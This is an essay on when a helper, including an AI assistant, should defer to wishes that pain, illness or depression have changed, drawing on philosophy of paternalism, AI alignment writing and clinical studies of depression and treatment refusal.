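# Deferring to preferences changed by suffering or diminished agency

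## What does it mean to defer to a preference that suffering has changed?

Pain, illness and despair change what people want. Someone with a long illness may lose interest in things they used to enjoy, refuse a treatment they would once have accepted, or stop answering their friends. Anyone who helps them, whether a doctor, a relative, a paid carer or an AI assistant with access to their calendar and email, then has to decide how much the new wish counts. Philosophers treat this as a problem of autonomy, paternalism and well-being. Doctors and courts face it when a patient refuses treatment. Researchers in AI ethics began studying it around 2020, when they were working out which of a person's wishes a machine should learn to serve.

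A helper who deals with chronic pain will often be dealing with depression as well. Chronic pain, meaning pain that lasts more than three months, affects about 21% of adults. *Prevalence of Depression and Anxiety Among Adults With Chronic Pain* (Aaron, Ravyts and colleagues, 2025) pooled 376 studies covering 347,468 adults with chronic pain and found clinical symptoms of depression in 39.3%, against 13.9% of people in comparison groups. The rate varied by condition (54.0% for fibromyalgia, 29.1% for osteoarthritis). Symptoms above a questionnaire cutoff are not a diagnosis, however. The rate of diagnosed major depression was 36.7% overall, but only 13.7% in the five samples that researchers recruited outside clinics. None of these figures shows that depression produced any particular wish.

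Consider an invented patient, Mara. She has had chronic pain for three years and has been depressed for four months. While she was well, before the depression set in, she told her AI assistant to keep her physiotherapy and her friends' visits going. She now asks it to do the following:

- (A) give away her climbing gear, which she no longer misses;
- (B) decline a second operation, because she knows what recovery from the first was like;
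- (C) cancel physiotherapy and the visits and send her resignation, because nothing will help.

### Preference, authority and deference

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time, whether or not they act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls this a subjective comparative evaluation. What a person chooses can differ from what they prefer, although some economists have tried to define preferences purely by choice. In *Respect for what?*, the philosopher Kalle Grill gives the example of a vegetarian who picks up a beef wrap by mistake, and so has chosen the beef while still preferring not to eat it.

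A preference has authority when it settles what a helper should do, even if the helper thinks the choice unwise. To defer to a person's preference is to act on it because it is theirs, without substituting one's own judgement. Two cases in the philosopher Daniel Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) show that deference is more demanding than it looks.

Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands the surgery but refuses it because he does not think it is worth the risk. His doctor may try to change his mind, but she must not operate unless he agrees. Groll calls Bob's will "structurally decisive". His refusal works like an order, so it excludes the doctor's opinion about what is good for him from the decision, however strong that opinion is.

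Carl needs the same tube and refuses it just as firmly. He is confused about where he is, holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, and has never counted as competent to make such decisions. The person deciding for Carl might still decide against the tube, because forcing surgery on a man so set against it would do him more harm than good. Carl's will is then "substantially decisive", meaning that it determines the outcome by being the weightiest consideration in a judgement about what is good for him. Both men avoid surgery because they do not want it, but if the benefits of the tube were greater, or Carl's resistance weaker, the decision about Carl could change, while the decision about Bob would stay the same.

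This matters for Mara because it leaves an option between deferring to her wishes and ignoring them. Groll describes meeting clinicians who thought an incompetent patient's wishes counted for nothing, and others who wanted to respect those wishes as they would anyone's. He thinks both were half right, because a wish without authority can still weigh heavily. The law distinguishes patients like Bob from patients like Carl by their capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Mara is harder to place than either man because she isn't confused about where she is or what an operation involves, but she may still be badly wrong about whether anything can help her.

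### What suffering can do to a preference

Suffering can inform a preference. Mara's refusal of the operation (B) is the clearest case, since she has been through one recovery and knows something she did not know before. Decision theorists have a simple model of this kind of change, which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1977. A person's utility for an option $X$, written $U(X)$, is the average value of all the ways the world could be in which $X$ happens, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. When she learns that some proposition $A$ is true, her new utility is

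$$U_A(X) = U(A \cap X)$$

In words, she now values $X$ at whatever she used to value $X$ and $A$ together. Nothing about her underlying values has moved.

Later versions of the model allow beliefs to shift without becoming certain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Mara rates an operation with an easy recovery at +10, one with a terrible recovery at −6, and no operation at 0. If she thinks a terrible recovery has a 20% chance, the operation is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8, and she accepts. If she has learned from the first operation that the chance is closer to 80%, it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8, and she refuses. Only her estimate of the risk has changed; she rates the outcomes as she did before. A helper who overrode her refusal because of her earlier preference would be acting on her earlier, mistaken estimate.

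Suffering can also change the values behind a preference. Mara's request about the climbing gear (A) need not rest on any new fact. She simply cares less about climbing than she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out an awkward feature of such changes: a new ranking of two things leaves open where everything else now belongs. That Mara would rather have an empty cupboard than a rope does not tell her assistant whether she still wants to see the friends she climbed with. (If she stopped missing climbing only because it was out of reach, philosophers would call hers an adaptive preference, and some would discount it.)

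The line between informing and changing values is not perfectly sharp. Mara may have known before the first operation that recovery would hurt, and learned only how much that sort of pain matters to her. In the toy example, that would change the −6. In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further, arguing that stable preferences plus new information could explain a wide range of apparent preference changes, including addiction. The Encyclopedia entry doubts that this explains all of them, and Mara's lost interest in climbing is the sort of case that makes this doubt reasonable.

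Finally, suffering can impair the process that forms a preference. *The World According to Suffering* (Kauppinen 2019) describes how this might happen. People ordinarily perceive things as inviting action, so a phone that has just buzzed appears as something to check. To suffer, on Kauppinen's view, is for one's whole situation to appear to call for a change that one cannot bring about. In depression, very little seems inviting, and nothing seems to lead anywhere worthwhile. Mara's third request (C) fits this description. "Nothing will help" is a judgment about physiotherapy, friends and work all at once. The main reason to distrust it is that a depressed person could reach it whatever the facts about physiotherapy were.

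But an altered view of the world is not enough to discredit a wish. Kauppinen quotes the philosopher Havi Carel on life with chronic breathlessness, in which her hiking boots "sit leaden in a cupboard" and no longer bring a walk to mind. Her boots are much like Mara's climbing gear, and Carel is not mistaken, because hiking really has become too hard for her. If Kauppinen is right, all suffering involves some change of this kind. Nobody who suffers could then refuse anything with authority if the change alone were enough to discredit a wish. A wish's authority seems to depend on whether the person's outlook still responds to the facts.

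Mara's requests are also simpler than real ones. A patient could refuse surgery partly because of what suffering has taught them and partly out of hopelessness, and might not be able to say how much each contributed.

### Three basic answers

One answer is to follow the present preference. The economist Robert Sugden holds a version of this view for public policy. He thinks choices deserve respect even when no coherent set of preferences lies behind them, because people identify with the self that acts. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a strict anti-paternalism on similar grounds, appealing to each person's sense that their choices are theirs to make. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) rejects a family of views it calls "preferentist", including the view that a system aligned with one person should act to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.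 An assistant that aimed to satisfy Mara's current wishes would carry out all three requests. Feinberg might not have wanted it to, because, as Grill notes, he made an exception for "substantially nonvoluntary" choices and counted derangement among the things that make a choice less than voluntary.

Another is to follow the idealised preference, meaning what the person would want if better informed, calmer or reasoning well. The philosopher Richard Arneson defines it as what someone would prefer after thorough deliberation with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. John Stuart Mill's example of the unsafe bridge, from *On Liberty*, anticipates the idea. A passer-by who has no time to shout a warning may seize a man about to step onto the bridge, since the man does not want to fall into the river. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges, and Sarah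 Conly defends outright coercion, partly on the ground that both help people get what they themselves want. Grill holds that choices and actual preferences all deserve some respect, and that informed, coherent preferences deserve more. For Mara's third request the idealised answer looks attractive, because a calm Mara would probably keep her physiotherapy, but nobody can consult a calm Mara. Arneson's conditions of calm and full information may also conflict here, if the calm that lifts her despair also dulls her sense of how bad the recovery was.

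The remaining answer is to do what is good for the person, whatever they want, as Groll's decision-maker does for Carl. This fits most naturally with objective-list theories, on which certain things are good for people whether or not they desire them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* counts Aristotelian accounts of flourishing among these. Some AI researchers now defend this approach. *Position* (2026) argues that language models should be trained to serve users' long-term well-being, because systems that advise people about their lives should not aim mainly to please them in the next reply. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support flourishing, which they take to include health, meaning, character and close relationships.

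Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that a system with hidden ideas about the good life could push users toward them in the name of kindness. Their remedy is "consented guidance", in which users authorise the system to bring their immediate actions into line with their own higher-order goals. Mara's instruction to keep the physiotherapy and visits going looks like such an authorisation. But this remedy changes the answer. The assistant would be keeping Mara's appointments because she once asked it to, so its reason would come from her earlier will. The remedy also leaves open whether she can withdraw the authorisation now.

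### Why no blanket rule fits Mara

Blanket deference works for Mara's first two requests, about the climbing gear and the operation. Her changed values are still hers, and her knowledge of recovery makes her refusal of surgery better founded than her earlier consent. Blanket deference fails on the third request, where the assistant would cut off her treatment, her company and her income because of a belief that depression may well have produced. This would also violate the one instruction she gave when she was well.

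Blanket override, the rule that a preference loses its authority whenever suffering has changed it, gets the third request right and the other two wrong. It would hold Mara to a hobby she has outgrown. Worse, it would push her toward surgery by discarding the best evidence anyone has about how hard the surgery is on her. The rule would also be drastic as a general policy. If a depression score above the cutoff were enough to trigger it, more than a third of the people in the studies that Aaron and colleagues pooled would lose the final say over their own treatment.

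The subtler answers have the same problem. Idealising Mara's preference about the climbing gear may give different results depending on whether we start from her current values or those she had three years ago, and full information does not determine which to start from. Deciding about the operation according to what is good for her requires judging how much her dread of recovery should weigh against a surgeon's forecast, which is close to the question she was trying to settle by refusing.

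A defender of blanket deference can admit the failure and still want the rule. Groll notes that Mill, John Rawls and Joseph Raz each developed a version of the idea that the practice of giving people authority can be justified by the good it does overall, even when a particular exercise of that authority does none. Helpers misjudge too, and a helper who is allowed to override requests will sometimes override someone like Bob. This is a serious argument, and whether it succeeds depends on how often requests like Mara's third one come up, how much damage they do, and how reliably anyone can tell them apart from the others.

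### How the worry entered AI ethics

Early work on aligning AI with human values leaned heavily on learning from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what a person does and infers a reward function, a numerical stand-in for the preferences that would make that behaviour optimal. Stuart Russell, a leading proponent of building AI around human preferences, named preference change as a difficulty in 2019. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) presented a fuller philosophical challenge. Gabriel distinguished six things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. He wrote that it is unclear why preferences revealed by behaviour should have "weight or authority" in deciding what the system does.

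Some of his criticism is technical. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, so a system that sees Mara skip physiotherapy cannot tell whether she dislikes it or has lost hope in it. His main objections are moral:

- People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction, extreme impatience or a wish to hurt themselves.
- People have preferences about how others live, some of them malicious, and satisfying these can cost other people their freedom or happiness.
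- Preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with little opportunity and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others do.

The self-harm objection applies directly to Mara's third request, and the adaptation objection may apply to her climbing gear. Neither applies to her refusal of the operation, which is some evidence that Gabriel's objections identify the right cases. But they do not single out illness, and a system built to screen for addiction or poverty could miss a depressed user.

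Gabriel did not think that switching to informed preferences would solve the problem, because a person can be fully informed, reason well about means, and still want to harm themselves. He found aligning AI with people's interests more promising, since such a system would not assist in self-harm, and he proposed a rough limit that AI should not harm human interests. He thought this was also incomplete, and favoured principles that let people direct AI within objective constraints. In Mara's case, a limit on harming her interests would probably block the third request. Whether it would also block her refusal of surgery depends on how much weight is given to autonomy, which Gabriel counts as part of well-being.

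Six years later, practice has changed less than theory. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the complaint that methods for training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging. According to *Position*, many assistants handle autonomy by complying with the prompt unless a safety rule intervenes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives a richer account, in which a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values coexist, shift with bodily state and circumstance, and can conflict. Mara's wish to be free of appointments, her goal of recovering and her idea of herself as someone who works could all be real at once. Even if her assistant recognises all three, it still has to work out which one to obey.

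## What do pain, illness and despair do to what people want?

People seem to respond to long illness in two ways. Many adapt and come to rate as good a life that outsiders would dread. Others come to want less of everything, sometimes including life itself. Most research on adaptation measures how good people judge their life or health to be, while most research on despair measures mood together with the wish to live or die. Ratings and mood scores don't measure preferences. Asking people whether they would want a particular treatment gets closer to the sort of wish that Mara puts to her AI assistant. The studies comparing the same people's answers about treatment before and after a depression lifted are small, and most date from the 1990s.

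### Most disabled people rate their lives as good

In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger used the term "disability paradox" to describe how people with serious disabilities often report a good quality of life when outsiders assume they are miserable. They interviewed 153 people with a range of physical disabilities. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as excellent or good. That paper's British research team had earlier found that over 70% of stroke survivors, most of them with some remaining disability, rated their health as good or excellent.

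The paradox holds up, though in a weaker form than its proponents sometimes claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) discusses a 2023 literature review by the philosopher Avram Hiller, who found strong support for the claim that most disabled people lead good lives. He also found that in most studies disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than non-disabled people rate theirs, and much lower for certain disabilities. Outsiders are therefore too pessimistic about disabled people's lives, but this doesn't show that disability makes no difference to well-being.

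Pain may be one of the things people adapt to least. *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* notes that the people who gave Albrecht and Devlieger more negative answers frequently reported pain and fatigue. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people living with a feeding tube and ALS, which causes progressive paralysis, argues that people report the good things they still experience, and that constant pain or exhaustion interferes with having good experiences at all. Albrecht and Devlieger thought instead that people report the balance of good and bad in their lives. If *A Matter of Taste?* is right, someone might adapt to a wheelchair much more easily than to constant pain.

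### Changed standards and changed priorities

A high rating from a sick person could mean that their life is going well, or that they now use the scale differently. Psychologists call the second possibility response shift. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz, who developed the idea, separated three changes that can alter what a person's self-rating means:

- recalibration, a change in internal standards (Mara calls today's pain a 6, but would have called it a 9 three years ago);
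- reprioritisation, a change in how much each part of life counts (she cares less about climbing and more about her friends);
- reconceptualisation, a change in what she takes "quality of life" to mean.

A helper should care which of these has happened, because recalibration changes the rating a person gives on a questionnaire but may leave all their preferences unchanged. Reprioritisation is a change in preference, so a helper who corrected for it as if it were a measurement error would disregard what the person now wants.

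Researchers often look for response shift with a "then-test". After a treatment, they ask patients to re-rate how they were at the start, and compare the answer with the rating the patients gave at the time. This relies on patients remembering how they used to be. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,597 results from 171 studies that used this test or other methods. The average probability of detecting a shift was 0.20. It was 0.29 for recalibration and 0.14 for the other two changes combined, so the evidence is weakest for the changes that matter most to a helper. In the 96 studies that allowed an estimate of size, the average shift was 0.30 standard deviations, which is fairly small. That figure may be too high. The analysis ignored the direction of each shift, because studies differed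 in which direction they expected, so the average size would be above zero even if the shifts were pure noise.

Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, examined how often response shift affects what studies conclude. Of 173 studies, 89 gave enough information to tell, and in 61 of those (69%) allowing for response shift altered a conclusion about how patients had changed. It altered a decision, such as whether a treatment counted as effective, in only 8%, but few researchers had looked at decisions, so the low figure is not very reassuring.

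### Who is wrong about life with a colostomy?

Health economists rate conditions on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). One common method is the time trade-off, which asks how much life a person would give up to be rid of a condition. Someone who values ten years with the condition the same as eight years in full health gives it a value of 0.8. Answering this question is more like making a choice than rating one's satisfaction is, although nobody actually gives up the two years.

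Patients often value their own condition more highly than the public does. *Decision-making strategies* cites older studies in which dialysis patients rated their health at 0.56 while others estimated 0.39, and people with a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag) rated theirs at 0.92 while others estimated 0.80. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, patients valued severe bowel disease at 0.73 and the public at 0.65, but the two groups agreed almost exactly about mild disease. *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* notes that two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about whether there is a systematic difference.

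Where the gap does appear, recalibration is probably not the main reason, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. Healthy people who imagine a disability think mostly about what would change, forget how much would stay the same, and underestimate how well people adapt. An experiment by Peter Ubel, Christopher Jepson and George Loewenstein supports this explanation, because prompting people to think about ways of adapting shrank the gap.

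Patients also make prediction errors, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, 44 people with spinal cord injuries rated their health in three interviews and predicted their later ratings. They expected their ratings to rise by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 between the first and last interviews, but the actual rise was 0.06, which could have been due to chance.

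People who have recovered from a condition may misremember what it was like, even though they have experienced life both with and without it. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, along with 567 members of the public. The former patients valued life with a colostomy far lower than current patients did, and about as low as people who had never had one. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* puts the gap in utility values between former and current patients at 0.20. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues suggest that the former patients were relying on a theory of how bad a colostomy must be, rather than remembering what it was like.

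A later study by some of the same researchers suggests another explanation. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 people for six months after bowel surgery that left them with an external bag. The change was permanent for 30 of them and potentially reversible for the other 41. On a scale from 0 (worst possible life) to 10 (best), the permanent group's rating rose from 5.57 to 6.89, while the reversible group's fell from 5.80 to 5.29. Life satisfaction followed the same pattern. The researchers think that hope of a reversal made it harder to adapt.

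If they are right, the former patients in the 2006 survey may have accurately remembered a bad time. All of them had had reversible colostomies, so perhaps they never adapted. The six-month study can't settle the question, because patients weren't randomly assigned to the two groups (though anatomy mostly determines who can have a reversal) and only 33 people gave usable ratings at both the beginning and the end. Still, it is a reason to be careful about assuming that a person's judgment after recovery should simply override the one they made while sick.

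### Chronic pain can reverse the gap

People without chronic pain seem to underestimate how bad it is. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, gave 2,656 American internet users a description of either mild or severe chronic pain and asked them to value life with that pain using a time trade-off. Respondents in severe pain put a lower value on life with mild chronic pain than respondents with mild pain or none did. Respondents in moderate or severe pain also put a lower value on life with severe chronic pain than respondents without pain did. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that pain has no outward sign and is hard for outsiders to picture.

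This is a single conference abstract, so we should not rely on it too heavily. But the sample was large, the descriptions were randomly assigned, and the result fits what Albrecht and Devlieger's less contented interviewees reported. It is a reason not to apply the optimistic conclusion of the colostomy studies to someone like Mara. A helper who assumes that she will get used to the pain, or that it can't be as bad as she says, may be making a mistake typical of outsiders.

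### The will to live in terminal illness

The best-known evidence for movement in the other direction comes from a palliative care unit in Winnipeg, Canada. Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked 168 cancer patients to mark their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day throughout their stay. The median change was below 10 millimetres, whether the two ratings were twelve hours or thirty days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres between ratings twelve hours apart and 68 millimetres between ratings thirty days apart.

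Together, the two sets of figures describe patients whose will to live was steady most of the time, with occasional severe dips or recoveries. People often cite the second set alone as proof that the will to live is unstable. But those figures are maximums, which pick out each person's most extreme moment, and the thirty-day figure can only come from patients who stayed that long, when the average stay was 22 days. For a helper, one very low reading is therefore poor evidence of what a person will want tomorrow, though a run of similar readings is much better.

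Psychiatric News reported that Chochinov and Tataryn later grouped the same patients by how their ratings changed over time. *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (Julião, Antunes and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar study of 107 patients in Portugal and Spain, who rated themselves once a day for thirty days.

| Course of the will to live | Winnipeg | Portugal and Spain |
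|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 58% | 54% |
| Moderate throughout | 11% | 17% |
| Low throughout | 3% | 4% |
| Falling | 18% | 22% |
| Rising | 10% | 3% |

The two studies agree despite being some thirty years apart, which makes the broad pattern one of the better-supported findings in this area. Most dying patients who are well enough to answer want to go on living, and roughly a fifth lose some of that will over the period. The restriction to patients well enough to answer matters, however, because only 29% of the patients admitted in Winnipeg met the criteria and agreed to take part, and the Iberian patients completed about 69% of their daily forms. The share of people who regain a will to live is much less certain, because it is based on 16 patients in one study and three in the other.

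In Winnipeg, the four main predictors of the will to live were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being, and their relative importance shifted over time. Pain was not among them. *Physician-assisted suicide*, a review of the literature for British doctors, also found that pain had no significant role in the wish for a hastened death in most studies, with two exceptions, and that hopelessness sometimes had a stronger effect than depression. But in *To Live or Die*, a study of people aged 100 and over, half of those unwilling to live longer were often or always in pain, compared with 22.9% of those who wanted to live longer.

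### Depression and the wish to die

People can lose some of their will to live without wanting to die, and can wish for death at times without having a settled desire for it. Chochinov, Wilson and colleagues (1995), in *Desire for death in the terminally ill*, interviewed 200 inpatients. Nearly half (44.5%) had at least occasionally wished that death would come soon, but only 17 (8.5%) had a serious and pervasive desire to die. Ten of those 17 (58.8%) had a depressive syndrome, compared with 7.7% of the other patients. The remaining seven were not depressed by the study's criteria.

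*Depression, Hopelessness, and Desire for Hastened Death in Terminally Ill Patients* (Breitbart, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2000) found a similar pattern among 92 cancer patients entering a palliative care hospital in New York. Wilson Jones (2026), in *"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death*, cites figures from the study showing that the desire for a hastened death was high in 47% of patients with major depression and 12% of the rest. The link looks weaker in a larger study of 988 terminally ill people, described in *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying*. Patients with depressive symptoms in that study were only 25% more likely to have seriously considered euthanasia or a doctor's help in dying. The figures may not conflict, because considering an option is milder than wanting to die, and depressive symptoms are milder than a diagnosis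 of major depression.

The link between depression and the wish to die is partly circular, because thoughts of death are among the symptoms doctors use to diagnose depression. The wish can also mean different things. *A bioethical perspective on the meanings behind a wish to hasten death* summarises a 2009 Canadian interview study in which some patients with advanced cancer thought of an earlier death as a hypothetical way out, some expressed despair when their symptoms worsened, and some, in their last weeks, were letting go. The same person could move between these at different times. A helper most needs to know which of these a patient means, and a questionnaire that gives them all the same score won't show that.

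### What happens when depression lifts

If depression produces some of these wishes, they should weaken when it lifts. In the 1995 study, they weakened in four of the six patients whom the researchers could interview again two weeks later, but that is a very small sample. Breitbart, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2010) provide better evidence in *Impact of treatment for depression on desire for hastened death*. They followed 372 patients with advanced AIDS for two months and offered antidepressants to those with major depression. The desire for death fell sharply in patients whose depression improved, but barely changed in those whose depression did not.

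This shows that mood and the wish to hasten death change together in the same people over time, which a single survey cannot show. It does not show that the medication caused the change, because patients were not randomly assigned to take it, and those who took it were not significantly more likely to recover from depression. Good palliative care, company or relief from other symptoms could have both improved mood and weakened the wish to hasten death. Wilson Jones, a psychiatrist who has worked with dying patients for decades and criticises the assisted dying bill for England and Wales, reports that all of her many patients who at first wanted to die stopped wanting to hasten death once they had proper support. She adds that this will not always happen. Her experience matters, but she had no comparison group.

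None of these studies tested pain relief. The closest hint is from Winnipeg, where the patients whose will to live rose had the worst nausea when they arrived. Chochinov and Tataryn suggest that treating nausea might restore the will to live, which is plausible but untested.

Preferences about treatment are closer to the decisions that helpers face, but the results on them are much less clear-cut. Lee and Ganzini (1994), in *The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy*, asked 50 depressed and 50 non-depressed older veterans whether they would want various life-sustaining treatments, now and in four imagined illnesses. Within six months, they interviewed 34 of the depressed veterans and 40 of the others again. Preferences did not change significantly, whether or not the depression had lifted. But the depressed patients' answers were less consistent over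 time than the others', except about resuscitation.

In *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences*, Ganzini, Lee and colleagues (1994) studied 43 psychiatric inpatients with major depression. After recovering, most did not want more treatment than they had before, but eleven (26%) clearly did. A psychiatrist had rated these eleven at the outset as more severely depressed, more hopeless, and more likely to overestimate the risks of treatment and underestimate its benefits.

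An Australian study, *Major depression and refusal of life-sustaining medical treatment in the elderly* (Hooper, Vaughan and colleagues, 1996), found a broader effect. It followed 22 older patients, most of them moderately depressed. Among the 18 who improved, the average number of treatments they wanted rose from 6.4 to 9.6 out of 14. About two-thirds of that increase was for an imagined illness with a good chance of recovery, where the average rose from 4.0 to 6.1 out of seven. When recovery was uncertain, it rose from 2.3 to 3.4, which was too small a change to rule out chance.

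Hooper and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement. They waited 88 days on average before asking again, compared with about 24 in the psychiatric inpatient study, and wishes might recover more slowly than mood. Their patients were mostly women, while the American ones were mostly men. Ganzini and colleagues also counted a change only if a patient wanted at least three more treatments on average, so they might have found more changes with a looser threshold. Depression does not always reduce how much treatment people want. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a study of more than 2,500 older people with chronic conditions in which the depressed wanted more treatment than the others.

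The firmest conclusion is that depression's effect on treatment refusals depends on its severity. A severely depressed and hopeless patient who refuses treatment may well accept it after recovering. Mildly depressed patients mostly seem to keep refusing after they recover, and the studies conflict on moderate depression. All three before-and-after studies asked about imagined illnesses, and none observed patients making a real decision.

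### How an illness could produce a refusal

A simple model helps to show what might be changing. Suppose physiotherapy costs Mara some effort today, $C$, and has a probability $p$ of bringing a benefit $B$ after a delay of $D$ months. Psychologists often describe how people shrink future rewards with a discount rate $k$, so that the value of going is

$$V = \frac{pB}{1 + kD} - C$$

With made-up numbers, let $B = 10$, $C = 2$, $D = 6$, $p = 0.5$ and $k = 0.1$. Then $V$ is about 1.1, and she goes. Any of these changes would make her refuse:

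- If hopelessness lowers $p$ to 0.2, $V$ is about −0.8.
- If she expects to enjoy recovery only half as much, so that $B$ is 5, $V$ is about −0.4.
- If the future counts for less, with $k$ at 0.5, $V$ is about −0.8.
- If pain doubles the effort of getting there, so that $C$ is 4, $V$ is about −0.9.

Her assistant would see the same cancelled appointment in each case, even though a false belief about $p$ is an error and a higher $C$ may be accurate. Changes in $B$ and $k$ are harder to classify.

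The evidence for the first route is the most direct, because Ganzini and colleagues found that the patients whose wishes later changed had misjudged risks and benefits. Hooper and colleagues cite earlier work in which this negative outlook disappeared on recovery, which suggests that it comes from the illness rather than the person's character. Michael Amlung and colleagues pooled laboratory studies in 2019 and found that, on average, people with major depression discount future rewards somewhat more steeply than healthy people. Those experiments mostly involve choosing between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, which differs from deciding whether to have surgery.

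Chronic pain may also affect risky choices. In 2004 A. Vania Apkarian and colleagues tested people with chronic pain on the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose money over time. Players with chronic back pain chose worse than matched volunteers, and players with complex regional pain syndrome, a severe pain condition that usually affects a limb, did worse still. This could mean that pain interferes with learning from losses. The study is weak grounds for doubting a particular patient's medical choice, since a patient who refuses a second operation has usually had far longer to think than a card player.

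### Predicting what one will want in another state

Loewenstein, the economist behind several of the adaptation studies, has a broader explanation for why people misjudge one another and themselves, which he calls the hot-cold empathy gap. People in a calm state underestimate how strongly pain, fear or craving will change what they want, and people in one of those states underestimate how much their wishes will change once it passes. A 1984 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski illustrates this with women's preferences about anaesthesia during childbirth. They tended to want to avoid it beforehand, to want it during active labour, and to prefer avoiding it again a month after the birth.

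The gap casts some doubt on both wishes Mara's assistant has on record. She had not yet been depressed when she asked it to keep her physiotherapy and her friends' visits going, and she may have underestimated how hard it would be to face a visitor in that state. Now that she is depressed, she may be unable to imagine wanting the visits again. In the colostomy studies, however, the calm outsiders made the opposite mistake and expected a lasting condition to be worse than it was. Someone who is well can therefore be too optimistic about enduring pain and too pessimistic about living with a disability, and an assistant that always sided with the calmer of two wishes would repeat both errors.

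## When does hardship discredit the preference it produces?

A helper who can't simply side with the calmer of two wishes might be able to tell from a wish's history whether to trust it. Since the early 1980s, philosophers have argued about whether others may discount adaptive preferences, such as those of people who have stopped wanting what they cannot have. Most of the debate concerns poverty and the subordination of women. Some philosophers use the term to ask whether a wish is really the person's own or whether satisfying it would do her good, while others use it to ask what her society owes her.

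### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term in *Sour grapes*, an essay of 1982, and expanded the argument in a book with the same main title a year later. He was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. In the fable told by Aesop and La Fontaine, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. He stops wanting the grapes only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his wants are a poor justification for keeping him away from them. Yet a utilitarian would see no loss in doing so, because he no longer wants them.

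Elster thinks some ways of adjusting to one's limits are compatible with autonomy. A fox who knows the grapes are out of reach might deliberately acquire a taste for some sweeter fruit that hangs lower, which Elster calls character planning. Adaptation, by contrast, changes the fox's preferences without his awareness. It tends to go further than the situation requires, and to make him think less of the grapes, whereas planning would make him value the lower fruit more.

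The difference between adaptation and character planning is hard to state exactly. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of it in Elster's book and rejects them all. The first is that adaptation is a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the onset of hunger, and that is no reason to distrust a desire to eat. The third is that drives shape a person's wants in adaptation, whereas in character planning her preferences about what to want shape them. Colburn answers this with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife raised to be obedient does not want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Her wish to be obedient is the higher-order preference, yet her upbringing makes that wish suspect, not her reluctance to wash the dishes.

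The fable also combines two changes that can occur separately. The fox stops wanting the grapes, and he comes to believe something false about them. If he had only stopped wanting them, he would have made no mistake. Mara's request to give away her climbing gear (A) looks like a lost desire, since she doesn't claim that climbing was never any good. Her request to cancel physiotherapy and her friends' visits and to resign (C) rests on the belief that nothing will help, which could be as wrong as the fox's.

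### Contentment under deprivation

Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) retells Amartya Sen's best-known example of adaptation to hardship, from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. That year, 48.5% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, although the widows had higher rates of malnutrition. Sen's explanation is that the widows had learned to expect very little. A government that allocated health care by complaints would have treated the men first. The example shows that contentment can be a poor guide to need, but it concerns ratings of health rather than preferences, a weakness it shares with most of the research on adaptation to illness.

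The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), arguing that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, including preferences that many women have held about their own lives. She and Sen are the leading proponents of the capability approach, which measures justice by what people have a real opportunity to do and be. Her list of central capabilities includes nourishment, bodily health, practical reason and emotional attachment.

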